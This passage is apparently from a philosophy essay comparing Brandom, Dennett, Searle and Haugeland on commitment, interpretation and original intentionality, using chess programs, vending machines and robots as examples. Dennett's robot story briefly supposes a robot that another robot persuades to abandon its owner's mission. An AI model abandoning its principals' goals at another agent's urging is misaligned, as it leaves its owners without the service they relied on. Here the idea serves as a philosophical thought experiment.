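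Besides desires, such patterns can come from a person's job or from a duty that holds for everyone. A bank employee who is going to work has a reason to wear a necktie if the bank requires it, whatever he would prefer. An observer can attribute this reason to him just by believing that he works at the bank and that the bank has this rule. He may have the reason without realising it. And if repeating some gossip would harm someone to no purpose, anyone has a reason not to repeat it, regardless of their job or desires. Brandom objects both to philosophers who reduce every reason for acting to a desire and to those who reduce every reason to a duty that holds for everyone.

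### More than a tendency to stay dry

A skylight with a rain sensor also tends to keep things dry. It closes when it rains, and its owner could predict this by saying it wants to keep the room dry and believes it is raining. If it stays open during a storm, it is faulty, and if that happens often enough, the owner will conclude that it doesn't have the tendency after all.

Suppose Ana says she is going to open her umbrella and then stands in the rain with it closed. Ben can ask her why, and she might say that she has changed her mind or that the wind would break the umbrella. If she still intends to open it and has no such reason for waiting, he can criticise her for not doing what she is committed to do. Her failure doesn't cancel the commitment, because without the commitment there would be nothing to criticise.

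Dennett also thinks people are open to criticism when they won't accept what follows from their own claims. But his standard is the rationality an interpreter assumes in order to make predictions. On Brandom's account, Ana has committed herself, in the view of others who make commitments in the same way. Brandom bases his argument against Dennett on this difference.

Brandom's account still relies on dispositions. To act on her intention, Ana needs a reliable tendency to respond to "I shall open my umbrella" by opening it. He regards this as the counterpart of perception, in which she responds to a bear by acknowledging the claim that a bear is there. Weakness of will occurs when Ana says "I should open my umbrella", and so attributes the commitment to herself, but this doesn't move her to act as "I shall" would. Brandom adds that people will credit someone with the ability to form intentions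 only if most of what she does makes sense. On his account, then, if a person almost never did what she said she would do, others would stop treating her as able to make commitments, rather than attribute a long list of broken ones to her.

Brandom also separates having an intention from having a reason. Ana acts intentionally if she opens the umbrella in acknowledgement of a practical commitment, even on a whim. She acts with reasons if she is entitled to the commitment, which she can show by giving suitable reasoning, even if she hadn't thought of it beforehand. She acts for those reasons only if that reasoning led her to acknowledge the commitment.

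A good justification therefore doesn't establish why someone acted. MacFarlane makes a similar point about claims. If challenged, Tom can defend his claim that an apple is ripe by pointing out that it is a red Winesap, even if he never inferred its ripeness from that. The score records that his claim now has support, but not how he arrived at it. Finding out why an agent acted requires evidence about causes as well as a convincing answer from the agent.

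On this account, "the agent wanted to pass the test" means that the agent treated "only this will pass the test" as a reason to act, and that others could properly criticise it for not acting accordingly. Reliably doing things that helped it pass is not enough. A chatbot's ability to defend its answers is relevant to whether it meets these conditions.

### Is a commitment an obligation?

Brandom says that commitment and entitlement correspond to the traditional notions of obligation and permission. In *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, Laurier (2009) argues that this can't be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. If you are obliged to do something, you are also permitted to do it, but people often have commitments to which they are not entitled, as Ana did in Ben's record after he challenged her. Laurier imagines someone who is committed to killing his neighbour because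 he said he would. It seems wrong to conclude that he has a reason to do it, at least in the sense in which people have reasons to do what they are entitled to do.

Laurier also finds no norm connecting one commitment to another. Someone committed to the sky's being red is thereby committed to its not being blue. She can't have the first commitment without the second, so it makes no sense to tell her that she ought to have the second. She can refuse to acknowledge it, but that would be irrational. Laurier therefore proposes to base the account on acknowledgements, which people can make or refuse. This would still allow criticism of Ana, since she acknowledged her intention. But acknowledging something is an intentional act, and Brandom was trying to explain intentionality without taking such acts for granted.

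The comparison with baseball suggests another answer, that a commitment could affect what people ought to do without being an obligation itself. MacFarlane points out that a strike isn't an obligation or a permission, but a batter with three strikes has to give up his turn. MacFarlane also imagines players who, instead of talking about commitments and entitlements, keep notebooks with a red column and a yellow column. They may punish anyone who has a sentence in the red column that isn't also in the yellow one. They are playing Brandom's game under other names, but nobody would think that writing a sentence in red means that someone is obliged to do something.

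MacFarlane thinks this answer creates a problem. Everyone understands what it is to be obliged to pay taxes, but it is much less clear what someone committed to the claim that frogs are amphibians is obliged to do. She can't be obliged to assert everything that follows from it, because that would take forever. If she is obliged to show, when challenged, that she is entitled to her commitment, we still need to know what the commitment is. And if the commitment is only an entry in the score, Brandom hasn't defined meaning in terms of what people ought to do, but has connected the two through a larger theory, as Davidson connects truth to the use of language.

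According to MacFarlane, Brandom's best option is to start with the scorekeeper, here Ben. Ben treats Ana as committed to a claim if he takes himself to be entitled to punish her unless she is entitled to the claim. His entitlement to punish her is an ordinary permission to act, but her entitlement to the claim still needs an explanation that doesn't presuppose commitment. MacFarlane leaves open whether Brandom can give one.

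Whatever the answer, criticizing Ana for standing in the rain requires only that the players can record her intention and may ask her about it when she doesn't act. The objection is more serious for Brandom's larger aim, which is to use what people do to one another to explain how her intention comes to be about an umbrella.

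## Whether attributed goals depend on an interpreter: Brandom's argument and Dennett's reply

When Dennett's two interpreters, Brown and Jones, bet on what Ella will do, each has beliefs about her and wants to win the bet. If Ella's beliefs consist in the success of somebody's interpretation, we can ask what Brown's and Jones's beliefs consist in. Brandom raises this problem near the end of the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, arguing that the intentional stance can't be the whole explanation of how anyone comes to have beliefs and goals, because only a being with beliefs and goals can adopt it.

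### From "ought" to "will"

For example, a chess computer could capture its opponent's knight, but would lose a rook by doing so. The opponent attributes to the computer the goal of winning and the belief that its rook is at risk. These attributions alone imply only that the computer ought not to capture the knight. To predict that it won't, the opponent must also make Dennett's assumption that the computer is rational.

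Brandom insists on separating the attributions from the assumption because an interpreter can give up the assumption and keep the attributions. If the computer takes the knight after all, its opponent can still say that it wanted to win, had registered the danger to its rook, and blundered. An astronomer who finds a planet where she didn't expect it may suspect her telescope, her theory or an unseen moon, but she can't say that the planet made a mistake.

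On this reading, someone who attributes beliefs and desires to a system says what it would be correct for the system to do. Brandom finds this idea in Dennett's own rule for making such attributions, and he accepts it. He disagrees with Dennett about where this standard of correctness comes from. The computer's opponent can tell a good move from a bad one and treat the capture as an error, but the prediction doesn't require the computer to be able to do the same.

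### Interpretable systems and interpreters

Brandom calls something a simple intentional system if others can make sense of its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. An interpreting system can also attribute beliefs and desires to others. A mouse that avoids a cat is a simple system, and so is a thermostat, if it qualifies at all. A person who explains what the mouse is doing is an interpreting system.

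A belief about the opponent that is attributed to a chess program has the same standing as the program's other attributed beliefs, even though chess programs may seem to blur this distinction. Many of them choose a move by working out the opponent's best reply, then their own best answer to it, and so on for several moves. This looks a lot like assuming that the opponent is rational and wants to win. An observer could say that the program takes the intentional stance toward its opponent, and might predict its moves better by doing so. But the observer would only be attributing one more belief to the program, which would need an interpreter if the program's other beliefs do.

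Brandom therefore needs a stronger sense of "interpreter", in which something can be an interpreter without an observer's help. Lauer (2009), in *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, tries to explain this sense. According to Lauer, a being has intentionality in the full sense only if words like "believes" are essential to specifying what it does, whereas for a thermostat they are merely usable. The being must also understand meaning, not just display it. The sentences in a book or on a computer's screen have content, and readers can judge them correct or incorrect, but the book and the computer don't understand that content.

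### "One if by land"

In April 1775, American rebels in Boston arranged to signal across the river which way British troops were leaving the city. Longfellow's later poem gives the code as "One, if by land, and two, if by sea". Two lanterns in a church steeple meant that the soldiers were going by water, but only because people who could already think about soldiers and boats had agreed on this code. Under the opposite code, the same two lanterns would have meant that they were leaving by land.

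The lanterns are a clear case of borrowed meaning. A chess computer doesn't get its goals in quite this way, because people can't give it the goal of winning just by agreeing that it has that goal. If players agreed that an ordinary chess program wanted to lose, they would predict its moves badly. A programmer can also be wrong about her own program's goals. If she tries to write an ordinary program but reverses a sign in the part that evaluates positions, it may give away its pieces whenever it can. Anyone who watches it play will then predict its moves best by treating it as trying to lose.

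The program's behaviour therefore limits which goals people can attribute to it. But on Brandom's reading of Dennett, it still depends on interpreters to have goals at all, because having goals consists in someone being able to make sense of it by attributing them. A drinks machine is more like the lanterns, because its owner decides which coin it is supposed to accept. The people who write a language-model agent's instructions have a large say in its assigned task. They have no such authority over its attributed goal, so a company can't make an agent want to be helpful by declaring that it does.

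### The interpreter's own beliefs

Brandom's objection is that three claims, each of which a defender of the intentional stance might accept, can't together explain intentionality:

1. A system has beliefs and goals because an interpreter can successfully adopt the intentional stance toward it.
2. An interpreter needs beliefs and goals of her own to adopt the stance. The chess player, for example, believes that the computer has registered her last move, and she wants to know what it will do next.
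3. The interpreter's beliefs and goals have the same explanation as everyone else's.

It follows that the chess player has beliefs because someone else, perhaps a spectator, can interpret her. The spectator needs an interpreter too. If this goes on forever, the theory never explains how anyone in the series comes to have beliefs. If the player and the spectator interpret each other, each one's beliefs presuppose the other's. Otherwise, some interpreters must have beliefs and goals for a different reason, in which case the third claim is false.

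How serious the regress is for Dennett depends on what he means by the first claim. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. If he meant that such a person must actually exist, the regress is a serious problem. But the patterns he describes in *Real Patterns* don't need anyone to notice them. On this version, the human player only needs to behave in a way that an interpreter could make sense of, so the regress doesn't start.

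But this version leaves the "ought" unexplained. A stray dot in Dennett's rows of bars is "wrong" only in the sense that it is an exception to a short description. When the computer loses its rook for a knight and its opponent calls the move wrong, she means that it was a bad move for something trying to win, not just that it was an exception. If she supplies the standard that makes it bad, the computer's goals depend on her. Otherwise, Dennett has to say where the standard comes from. His answer is natural selection for living things, and design and use for machines, which he also traces back to natural selection.

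### Where Searle and Brandom stop the regress

The philosopher John Searle stops the regress by denying that the stance explains human beliefs. He holds that people's mental states have intrinsic intentionality, which is a biological product of their brains and doesn't depend on how anyone treats them. He compares three remarks about thirst. Someone who says "I am thirsty" reports a real desire to drink. The French sentence "J'ai grand soif" is also about thirst, but only because French speakers use it that way. Someone who says that his lawn is thirsty speaks as if the lawn wanted water, though nothing in the lawn is literally about water. Searle treats talk of what a chess computer wants like the remark about the lawn.

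Searle's answer is simple, and it fits most people's sense that they know what they are thinking without consulting an interpreter. On Brandom's view, it fails to explain what makes a brain state a belief about one thing and not another, or what makes the belief correct. Searle thinks biology will eventually explain how brains produce intentionality, but Brandom doubts that facts about someone's brain could ever explain what she is obliged to say or do.

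Brandom keeps Dennett's idea that a being has beliefs and goals only if someone takes a certain attitude toward it, but he holds that members of a community take this attitude toward one another. Ana and Ben keep score on each other, so they don't need a third party to confer beliefs on them. He concludes that only communities have original intentionality. An individual can have beliefs and intentions in the full sense only by belonging to a group whose members treat one another as having them. A chess computer that takes no part in such a practice remains a simple system.

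Brandom's account replaces an endless series of interpreters with a circle unless Ana can treat Ben as committed without already having beliefs about him. This is why Brandom starts from practical responses such as punishment. But Ana's push is a punishment only if she is responding to something Ben did as a mistake. If we have to explain this by saying that she believes he broke a rule, the account is circular. Brandom's argument therefore requires a way of treating something as wrong that is more than a habit of pushing people but less than a belief.

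The community need not always consist of several people. The philosopher Allan Gibbard doubts that norms must be social, and asks whether a solitary thinker, like Robinson Crusoe before he met Friday, could hold himself to norms over time. According to a review of *Reading Brandom* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Brandom allows that this might work if Crusoe could treat his earlier or later self as a different party. The distinction between acknowledging a commitment oneself and attributing one to someone else is essential. On this view, a castaway would count as a community if he found his note from the day before saying "tomorrow I shall mend the roof" and reproached its writer for being too optimistic.

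### The theorist who looks on

Brandom also has to explain his own position as the theorist. When he describes a community whose members treat one another as committed, he seems to interpret them from outside, as the chess player interprets the computer. If the community has original intentionality only because Brandom can interpret it that way, its intentionality is derivative. His descriptions of his project often invite this worry. Lionel Shapiro points out that Brandom promises an account of what we are doing when we take something to have a certain content, and says that we are adopting a normative attitude toward it.

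Lauer tries to separate describing such a practice from taking part in it. Someone can say what counts as a serve or a won set in tennis without playing. In the same way, he suggests, Brandom wants to specify what people must do to count as making claims, in terms of commitments and entitlements. An onlooker with such a theory could establish that some strangers were talking to each other without understanding a word they said, and the strangers would be talking even if the onlooker never arrived. Lauer compares this onlooker to a future brain scientist who can tell from her instruments that an animal is in pain but doesn't know what the pain feels like.

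This helps only if the onlooker's description captures everything that matters, and Lauer doubts that it does. One of his tests is whether everyone in the community could be wrong together. Villagers who all agree on the proper way to greet someone can't be wrong about it, because their agreement makes it proper, but they could all agree that the well water is safe and be mistaken. An onlooker who records only which claims the villagers accept and which they punish has a list of their attitudes, and she can't tell from that list alone whether their claim about the water is true.

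In the last chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom gives up the idea that the theorist stays outside the practice she describes. To treat the villagers as making claims, the visitor has to keep score on them as they do on each other, which means using her own beliefs about wells and water to work out what follows from what they say. If she then tells them that their water is unsafe and they ask her how she knows, she has joined their practice.

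Lauer thinks this chapter dissolves the original problem instead of solving it. On his reading, we need both the participant's view and the onlooker's, and can't reduce either to the other. If he is right, Brandom can answer the charge that the villagers get their intentionality from the visitor, since they would hold each other to their claims without her. But Brandom hasn't described, from a neutral position, what turns a group of creatures into a group that makes claims.

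Sebastian Rödl states the same difficulty as a dilemma. Brandom has to describe commitments without relying on beliefs and intentions, because those are what he wants to explain. He also says that nobody can reduce commitments to non-normative facts. Rödl argues that no concept can meet both requirements. Brandom replies, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that making something explicit is different from giving a reductive explanation of it. This is a fair defence of his method, but it weakens his criticism of others, because he leaves norms unexplained in other terms just as Searle does with intrinsic intentionality.

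### The vending machine's first day in Panama

Dennett had developed his own way of stopping the regress before Brandom's book appeared. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), which he circulated in draft in 1986, he argues against Searle, Fodor, Fred Dretske and other philosophers who believe that human minds have original intentionality. His argument can also be used to construct a reply to Brandom.

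Dennett's reply returns to the drinks machine that ends up in Panama. Suppose the machine has worked in the United States for ten years, and on its first day in Panama it accepts a quarter-balboa. It might have correctly detected the local coin, or it might have mistaken the coin for an American quarter out of habit. Dennett thinks this depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it accepts quarter-balboas, then it was right. If someone shipped it to Panama by accident, its first response there means nothing, though people may soon find a use for it. Nothing inside the machine would settle the matter, not even a built-in counter that had recorded every coin since the machine left the factory.

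Dennett's opponents mostly agree with him about the machine. When Dennett raised a similar example in a discussion, Fodor at once called it irrelevant because, he said, artefacts have only derived intentionality. The opponents disagree when Dennett says the same about people. In one example, Jones unknowingly travels to a planet that has no horses but has animals called schmorses, which only a trained biologist could tell from horses. Jones looks out of a window and sees one. Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about whether he wrongly believes that it is a horse or rightly believes that it is a schmorse. Dennett thinks that Jones's belief is as open to interpretation as the state of the machine.

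### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett supports this with a story about a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401 and can't rely on her descendants to look after it, so she has to build something that will. A fixed installation could have a good supply of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through it. She builds a giant robot instead and goes to sleep inside it.

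The robot can't ask her for instructions, so it has to find energy, recognise dangers and make its own plans. Other people have had the same idea, and their robots compete with hers for fuel and fresh water, so it must be able to work out when cooperating with them is worth the risk. It also monitors its own internal states and can report on what they mean. Some of its projects may take a century, and some may be foolish. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission for a different one.

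Dennett rejects the view that all the robot's goals are derivative, however clever it is, because its owner built it to serve her purposes. He replies that the same reasoning would make human goals derivative, since organisms are, in Richard Dawkins's description, "survival machines" that natural selection has built around their genes. People can pursue aims that do nothing to spread their genes, and some pursue aims that prevent it, just as the robot can act against its owner's interests. If we still say that these people have goals of their own, we can't deny that the robot does just because it was designed for a purpose.

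This argument seems strong against anyone who thinks a machine can't have goals simply because it is an artefact. It doesn't show that every machine has goals, and the drinks machine is still a very poor candidate. Searle could still say that brains have some biological power that the robot lacks, but he would then have to identify this power, and couldn't rely on the fact that someone built the robot.

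Dretske partly agrees. He told Dennett that people could create an artefact that later acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. The artefact would have to learn, so that its internal states got their functions from its own experience and not from the engineers' plans. Fodor objects that there is no clear line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when its owner can use it mistakenly. Dennett adds that if learning over a lifetime can give a state its function, selection over many generations should be able to do the same for an animal's innate states.

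### Reasons that nobody had

Dennett holds that human thoughts derive their meaning from natural selection. Genes can't think, and he agrees that they design nothing, but natural selection can favour a feature for one reason and not another without representing any reasons. Hearts, for example, exist because they circulate blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest because this removes rivals for its foster parents' attention. The chick doesn't know the reason, and neither did anyone else when the behaviour evolved.

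This gives Dennett an answer to the regress. The chess player can interpret the computer because she belongs to a species that evolved the ability to interpret. Selection produced this ability without interpreting anything, so no further interpreter is needed. Selection also provides a standard of success and failure. A cuckoo that pushes out a stone and leaves the eggs has failed at something, even if no biologist records it.

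The standard is rough, however. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. We can say its eye wrongly signaled a fly, or that its eye correctly signaled a small dark moving thing and the error came later. If we describe the eye's job modestly enough, it never makes a mistake. Dretske and Fodor look for a fact that would settle what the signal really means. Dennett says we can only ask which description makes the best sense of the frog's design, and that sometimes more than one is acceptable. He accepts the same conclusion about what people mean.

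Accepting this creates a difficulty for Dennett's answer to Brandom. He says that when biologists decide what an organ or a signal is for, they take the intentional stance toward evolution and assume that it has produced good designs. If all functions depend on this stance, the standard by which the cuckoo fails seems to depend on biologists, and the regress may start again. Dennett's best response is that biologists need the stance to summarise facts about the past as a purpose, but the facts don't depend on anyone's stance. These facts are which cuckoos survived and which of their features made the difference. That seems to stop the regress, but only for purposes as loosely defined as the frog's.

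### The exchange over "Why?"

In 2010 Dennett contributed the essay "The Evolution of 'Why?'" to Routledge's *Reading Brandom*, a collection in which Brandom responds to his critics. Brandom starts with people who already ask each other for reasons, whereas Dennett wants to explain how such people came to exist. In his earlier essay, Dennett treats creatures that represent their own reasons as a late product of evolution, and holds that many reasons existed before anyone represented them. On this view, Ana's ability to ask Ben why he said that the bear was a cow would have a long evolutionary history, beginning with creatures that could not ask anything.

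In his reply to Gibbard in the same volume, Brandom offers his claim that norms are social in an "open-minded, irenic, experimental spirit". According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he grants that someone might instead follow Dennett and explain norms by good design, or follow Ruth Millikan and explain them by biological function. Millikan's view is a particularly close rival to Brandom's. Her essay *The father, the son, and the daughter* (2008) traces both views to the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, and finds hints in his work of an evolutionary explanation of norms as well as the social one that Brandom developed.

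This concession matters for the regress argument because, if natural selection could supply norms, a community isn't the only thing that can end the series of interpreters. The argument does show that Dennett can't explain all beliefs and goals by the stances that people actually take, which he had largely stopped trying to do by 1991. But it doesn't show that a system has goals only because someone interprets it as having them, or that a machine needs a community before it can have goals that we can use to predict what it does.

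Dennett's argument undermines the idea that a robot's goals can't be real because someone built it, but it is limited too, because natural selection provides only a standard of working well or badly. A cuckoo that fails to push out the eggs hasn't let anyone down. When Ana says that she will open her umbrella and then doesn't, Ben can ask her to explain herself, and how well she is adapted to rain is irrelevant. Dennett could reply that evolution also produced creatures who hold each other to their word, which is very likely true, but explaining how people came to make commitments doesn't by itself explain what a commitment is.

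Brandom and Dennett could come close to agreeing about the sleeping owner's robot. Suppose the robot agrees to share a spring with another robot, which then drains it. If the first robot merely lowers its estimate of the other's reliability, it has made a prediction and corrected it, as a good chess program would. But suppose the robots also demand explanations from each other, accept some excuses and reject others, and refuse to deal with robots that have none. Brandom would then have grounds for saying that the robots had original intentionality, even though their owners had built them only to keep the capsules safe and had been asleep the whole time.

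## The chess player and the scientist: Haugeland on original intentionality

In 1982 Haugeland would probably have agreed with Brandom about robots that demand explanations from one another and shun those that can't give one, because he too then thought that norms come from a community. He later decided that its members could hold one another to account and still not be right or wrong about anything beyond their own customs. He concluded that original intentionality also requires individuals who take responsibility for whether their way of dealing with the world works.

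### Creatures that keep one another in line

Haugeland (1982), in *Heidegger on Being a Person*, sets out the earlier view as a reading of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. He imagines creatures that copy their neighbours and try to stop them from behaving differently. They do this by nature, without thought or language. They only need to be able to react differently to different things and change one another's habits, for instance by punishment.

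Over time, their habits form clusters, which Haugeland calls norms. He compares this to the way range animals form herds because each one tends to stay near the others. Behaviour outside a cluster is improper as well as unusual, because the neighbours punish it. A norm doesn't have to benefit anyone, and it can outlast everyone who first followed it because the young learn the habits from their elders.

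Chess could exist in this way even if nobody had written down its rules. Onlookers would object if a player moved her king three squares. To object, they would have to treat the same piece as the king in many situations, such as when it is under attack or about to castle. The piece is a king because of its role in all these norms. Tools have roles too, so someone who scratches graffiti with a screwdriver misuses it, even if it works well. An ape that reaches for bananas with a stick can't misuse the stick, because the stick has no such role.

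Haugeland explains who is answerable for an action by imagining beehives that censure each other. If a bee visits a forbidden flower, the other hives sting her sisters, which makes her whole hive less likely to repeat the behaviour. Because the hive as a whole is punished and changes, the visit counts as the hive's behaviour rather than the bee's. Tools are different because people never hold them to account, however badly they perform.

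It is hard to say how a language model would fit into Haugeland's account. Training adjusts the model's parameters when its answers score badly, which might be like censuring a member of a community or like repairing a tool. Haugeland's conformists also censure others, and a model that only receives scores doesn't. But developers already use some models to grade other models' answers, so this can't be the whole difference between models and conformists.

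Even in 1982 Haugeland thought that being a person takes more than conforming. A priest who falls in love has two roles that make conflicting demands. He can attend to whichever demand is more pressing, or he can face the conflict and give up one of the roles. Haugeland calls the second response self-criticism and says "fully-human responsibility" requires it. He also describes a device that finds a strong move in any chess position but has no overall sense of trying to win. In his view it "doesn't really play chess" and only does a series of unconnected exercises. Dennett could reply that the device wants to win if assuming so predicts its moves.

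In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom objects that a habit of punishing certain acts is still only a habit. Suppose villagers beat anyone who enters a hut without carrying a leaf from a particular tree, and one night they beat a man whose leaf they failed to see. To call this a mistake, we need a standard for punishing correctly, and the facts about whom the villagers tend to beat don't provide one. Adding neighbours who punish unjust beatings doesn't help, since they can make mistakes too. Haugeland claimed only that censure gives the clusters "a de facto normative force", but Brandom asks what makes that force normative.

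### Why chess players insist on the rules

Haugeland later said that he had made a "grievous mistake" in treating social norms as the essence of the human way of life. He argued that social norms can't explain what Heidegger called authenticity, in which a person takes responsibility for a way of life as her own. His work on objectivity gives a separate reason to reject the view. A community can be wrong about whether its well water is safe in a way that it can't be wrong about its own greetings. In "Truth and Rule-Following", an essay in his 1998 book *Having Thought*, Haugeland says that an account of objectivity has a "fatal flaw" if it can't make sense of how everyone could be consistently wrong about something. Henry Jackman quotes this essay at length and criticises it in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*.

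Haugeland's answer relies on two kinds of skill. Mundane skills let a chess player recognise the pieces, move them and deal with her opponent. Constitutive skills let her tell whether what happens on the board meets the standards that make it chess. He calls these standards constitutive because bishops and checkmates would not exist without them.

Suppose Ana and Ben are playing chess, and Ana sees that the bishop she remembers on a light square is now on a dark one. Her memory and her eyesight conflict because bishops move only diagonally and so always stay on squares of one colour. Without that rule, she could conclude that the bishop had simply moved. Ana insists on this standard, so she looks for what went wrong. She may have misremembered or confused Ben's two bishops, or his sleeve may have knocked the piece sideways. If the pieces keep sliding about and she can't stop them, she and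 Ben will have to give up the game.

Haugeland says that a bishop's change of colour is conceivable but not possible in chess. Ana has the skills to notice such a change, but the constitutive standards of chess exclude it. Any such standards must exclude many things that people could recognise if they happened. Otherwise, no observation could ever show that something was wrong.

Haugeland thinks the same structure makes mistakes possible outside games. Someone looks across a field, sees what he takes to be a deer, walks closer and finds a cow. If his word "deer" meant whatever causes him to say it, it would mean "deer or distant cow", and he wouldn't have made a mistake. His two observations conflict only because he insists that deer don't turn into cows. All the close views then count against the distant one (in Haugeland's metaphor, they "gang up on" it).

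The observer also has to be stubborn. If he dropped the rule about deer and cows as soon as it caused trouble, no observation could count against another, and Haugeland says testing would then be a "farce".

For Dennett, the chess player can move between stances according to which one predicts best, but in "Pattern and Being" (1993), Haugeland writes, "Adopting a stance is taking a stand." On his view, someone who takes a stance toward things commits herself to certain standards for them and won't tolerate violations. When they violate those standards, she must either find out what went wrong and fix it, or give up treating them in that way.

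### Two kinds of responsibility

Haugeland told Costas Pagondiotis in the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006) that scientists face higher stakes than chess players because they can't choose how the world behaves. Science combines experimental skill with theories that allow only some of the results an experiment could produce, so results can conflict with theory. He says astrology isn't credible because astrologers don't risk such conflicts. Somebody who doesn't care whether results and theory conflict can't be a scientist.

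Haugeland distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. The first, which he calls ordinary, means "giving a damn" about whether theory and observation agree, and working to resolve any conflict. The second means facing the possibility that one must give up the whole theory or practice. It becomes necessary when long and serious efforts to resolve the conflict have failed, which the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a crisis.

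The history of astronomy contains an example of each. In the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the difference, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted place. Mercury's orbit also departed slightly from the prediction. Astronomers again looked for an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan, but they never found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity that replaced Newton's.

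The astronomers needed both kinds of responsibility. If they had abandoned Newton's theory as soon as Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they would have had no reason to search for Neptune. If they had been unwilling ever to abandon it, they could have kept positing unseen planets, and Mercury's orbit could never have shown that they were wrong.

Haugeland connects aboutness with responsibility. He thinks that to ask how anything can be about something is to ask how someone can be right or wrong about things in a way that depends on the things themselves. If a claim can't fail, it is empty to say that it succeeds. The planets alone can't make a theory about them fail. That also takes people who notice that the theory conflicts with what they see and who refuse to accept the conflict.

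Haugeland says the second kind of responsibility has to exist "at least sometimes and in some people". A chemist can therefore have thoughts about acids without ever having doubted the foundations of chemistry, as long as she works in a tradition in which some people would be ready to abandon those foundations.

### Ana's commitment and Ben's record of it

Haugeland and Brandom mean different things by commitment. On Brandom's account, Ana commits herself when she does something that entitles Ben to treat her as committed. Haugeland, as quoted in Crowell's *Commitment*, describes the commitment he has in mind as a "resilient and resolute first-person stance", not an obligation or a "communal status". If Ana let bishops move anywhere on the board, Ben could still record that she is committed to the rules of chess, but on Haugeland's account she would not be committed to them at all.

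The penalties differ too. If Ana breaks a commitment of Brandom's kind, Ben may criticise her or stop believing what she says. Someone who doesn't insist on the standards of chess no longer has a game, because there are no bishops or checks for her to deal with, even if nobody else ever finds out.

Haugeland's scientist still depends on other people. In "Authentic Intentionality" (2002), he says that thinkers must both maintain shared ways of understanding things and be open to revising or rejecting them. Ana didn't invent chess, and Einstein learned his physics from others. But when a shared way of understanding fails, an individual has to take responsibility for giving it up, perhaps while everyone else insists that it works. Brandom can also say that a whole community is mistaken, but on his account someone always says so from her own point of view. Haugeland tries to explain how the things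 themselves can count against everyone's point of view.

Crowell starts from Haugeland's idea and finds something paradoxical in commitment. One difficulty is that a person who binds only herself seems free to release herself whenever she likes. Haugeland can answer that she may release herself but can't choose the consequences. For example, an astronomer who stops caring whether Mercury's position fits her theory is no longer doing astronomy.

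Jackman raises a more damaging objection. He agrees that both kinds of skill are necessary, but thinks Haugeland makes only the mundane ones answerable to the world. On Haugeland's account, constitutive standards can turn out to be unworkable but never false. Suppose people treat being an animal as part of what makes something a cat, then discover that all the creatures they call cats have always been robots. On Jackman's reading, Haugeland has to say that there never were any cats, and that people must stop playing the "game" of dealing with them. It seems more natural to say that cats exist and that people were wrong about them.

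Haugeland allows people to revise constitutive standards but says that doing so changes the game. That is plausible for chess, because a game in which bishops move like rooks is a different game. It is much less plausible for inquiry, where people are trying to find out what the rules are. Jackman proposes that both kinds of skill should be open to correction, which Haugeland could accept without giving up his main point. The discoverers of the robot cats still have to notice the conflict and care enough to resolve it, whether they say that they have changed games or corrected a mistake.

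The objection matters more for beliefs and goals. Haugeland suggests that rationality is the constitutive standard for attributing beliefs and desires, so an interpreter who can't explain away someone's irrationality must give up the attempt. Jackman points out that nearly everyone has some inconsistent beliefs. Stich's lemonade seller, who is bad at sums, raises the same problem for Dennett. On Haugeland's view, enough conflict among an AI agent's apparent goals would show that it had no goals at all.

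### Whether recognising a pattern takes commitment

"Pattern and Being" also criticises Dennett's account of real patterns, which he illustrated with rows of noisy dots. Haugeland finds two ideas of a pattern in it: something that someone can recognise, and an orderly arrangement of smaller elements, such as dots, whether or not anyone recognises it. He doubts that a single definition can combine them, because people would then apparently have to recognise the elements before they could recognise the pattern, and he thinks recognition often doesn't work that way.

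Dennett (1993), in *Back from the Drawing Board*, accepts a smaller criticism, that he sometimes wrote about the reality of a pattern's elements when he meant the reality of its features. But he thinks he can combine the two definitions of a pattern, because any sequence that isn't mathematically random contains a pattern that some possible observer could recognise, even if that observer has to be the whole universe. The pattern is therefore recognisable in principle without depending on any particular observer's abilities.

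He also denies that people must recognise the elements first. The written words "boat" and "coat" differ only in their first letters, but a reader who sees "boat" from a distance may recognise it from its context and only then make out the "b". Someone could even recognise the word without knowing any letters. This seems to answer Haugeland's point about elements, because two patterns can differ in their elements even if nobody uses the elements to tell them apart.

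The remaining disagreement is about what recognition is. By "recognise" Dennett meant only that a system tells things apart and responds to them differently, as a drinks machine does with coins, and he says he should perhaps have used a more technical word. Haugeland means something that can be correct or incorrect by standards the recogniser insists on. A drinks machine that accepts a worthless metal disc doesn't care, though its owner may. Dennett's sense is enough to identify which patterns exist in a system's behaviour, but not to establish whether the system itself can be wrong. For that, Dennett would look to the system's design and history.

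Dennett is also reluctant to enter the larger debate about what exists. He says he will feel obliged to answer once philosophers agree about easier cases, such as haircuts, centres of gravity and the North Pole. In his experience, scientists have never had to wait for them to agree. Haugeland thinks Dennett is taking a position on what exists whether he wants to or not.

### Can a computer refuse?

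In 2006 Haugeland said he was "quite confident" that computational machines are incapable of taking responsibility for what they value and do. He had studied artificial intelligence for decades, and coined the name "Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence" for the approach that tried to build intelligence from stored facts and explicit rules for manipulating symbols. He told Pagondiotis that one failure of this approach was that its programs couldn't identify which facts were relevant. Given the sentence "The box was in the pen", a translation program has to infer that the pen is probably a playpen, because most boxes don't fit inside a fountain pen. If the previous sentence is about missing microfilm, the box may be tiny and the pen may be a fountain pen.

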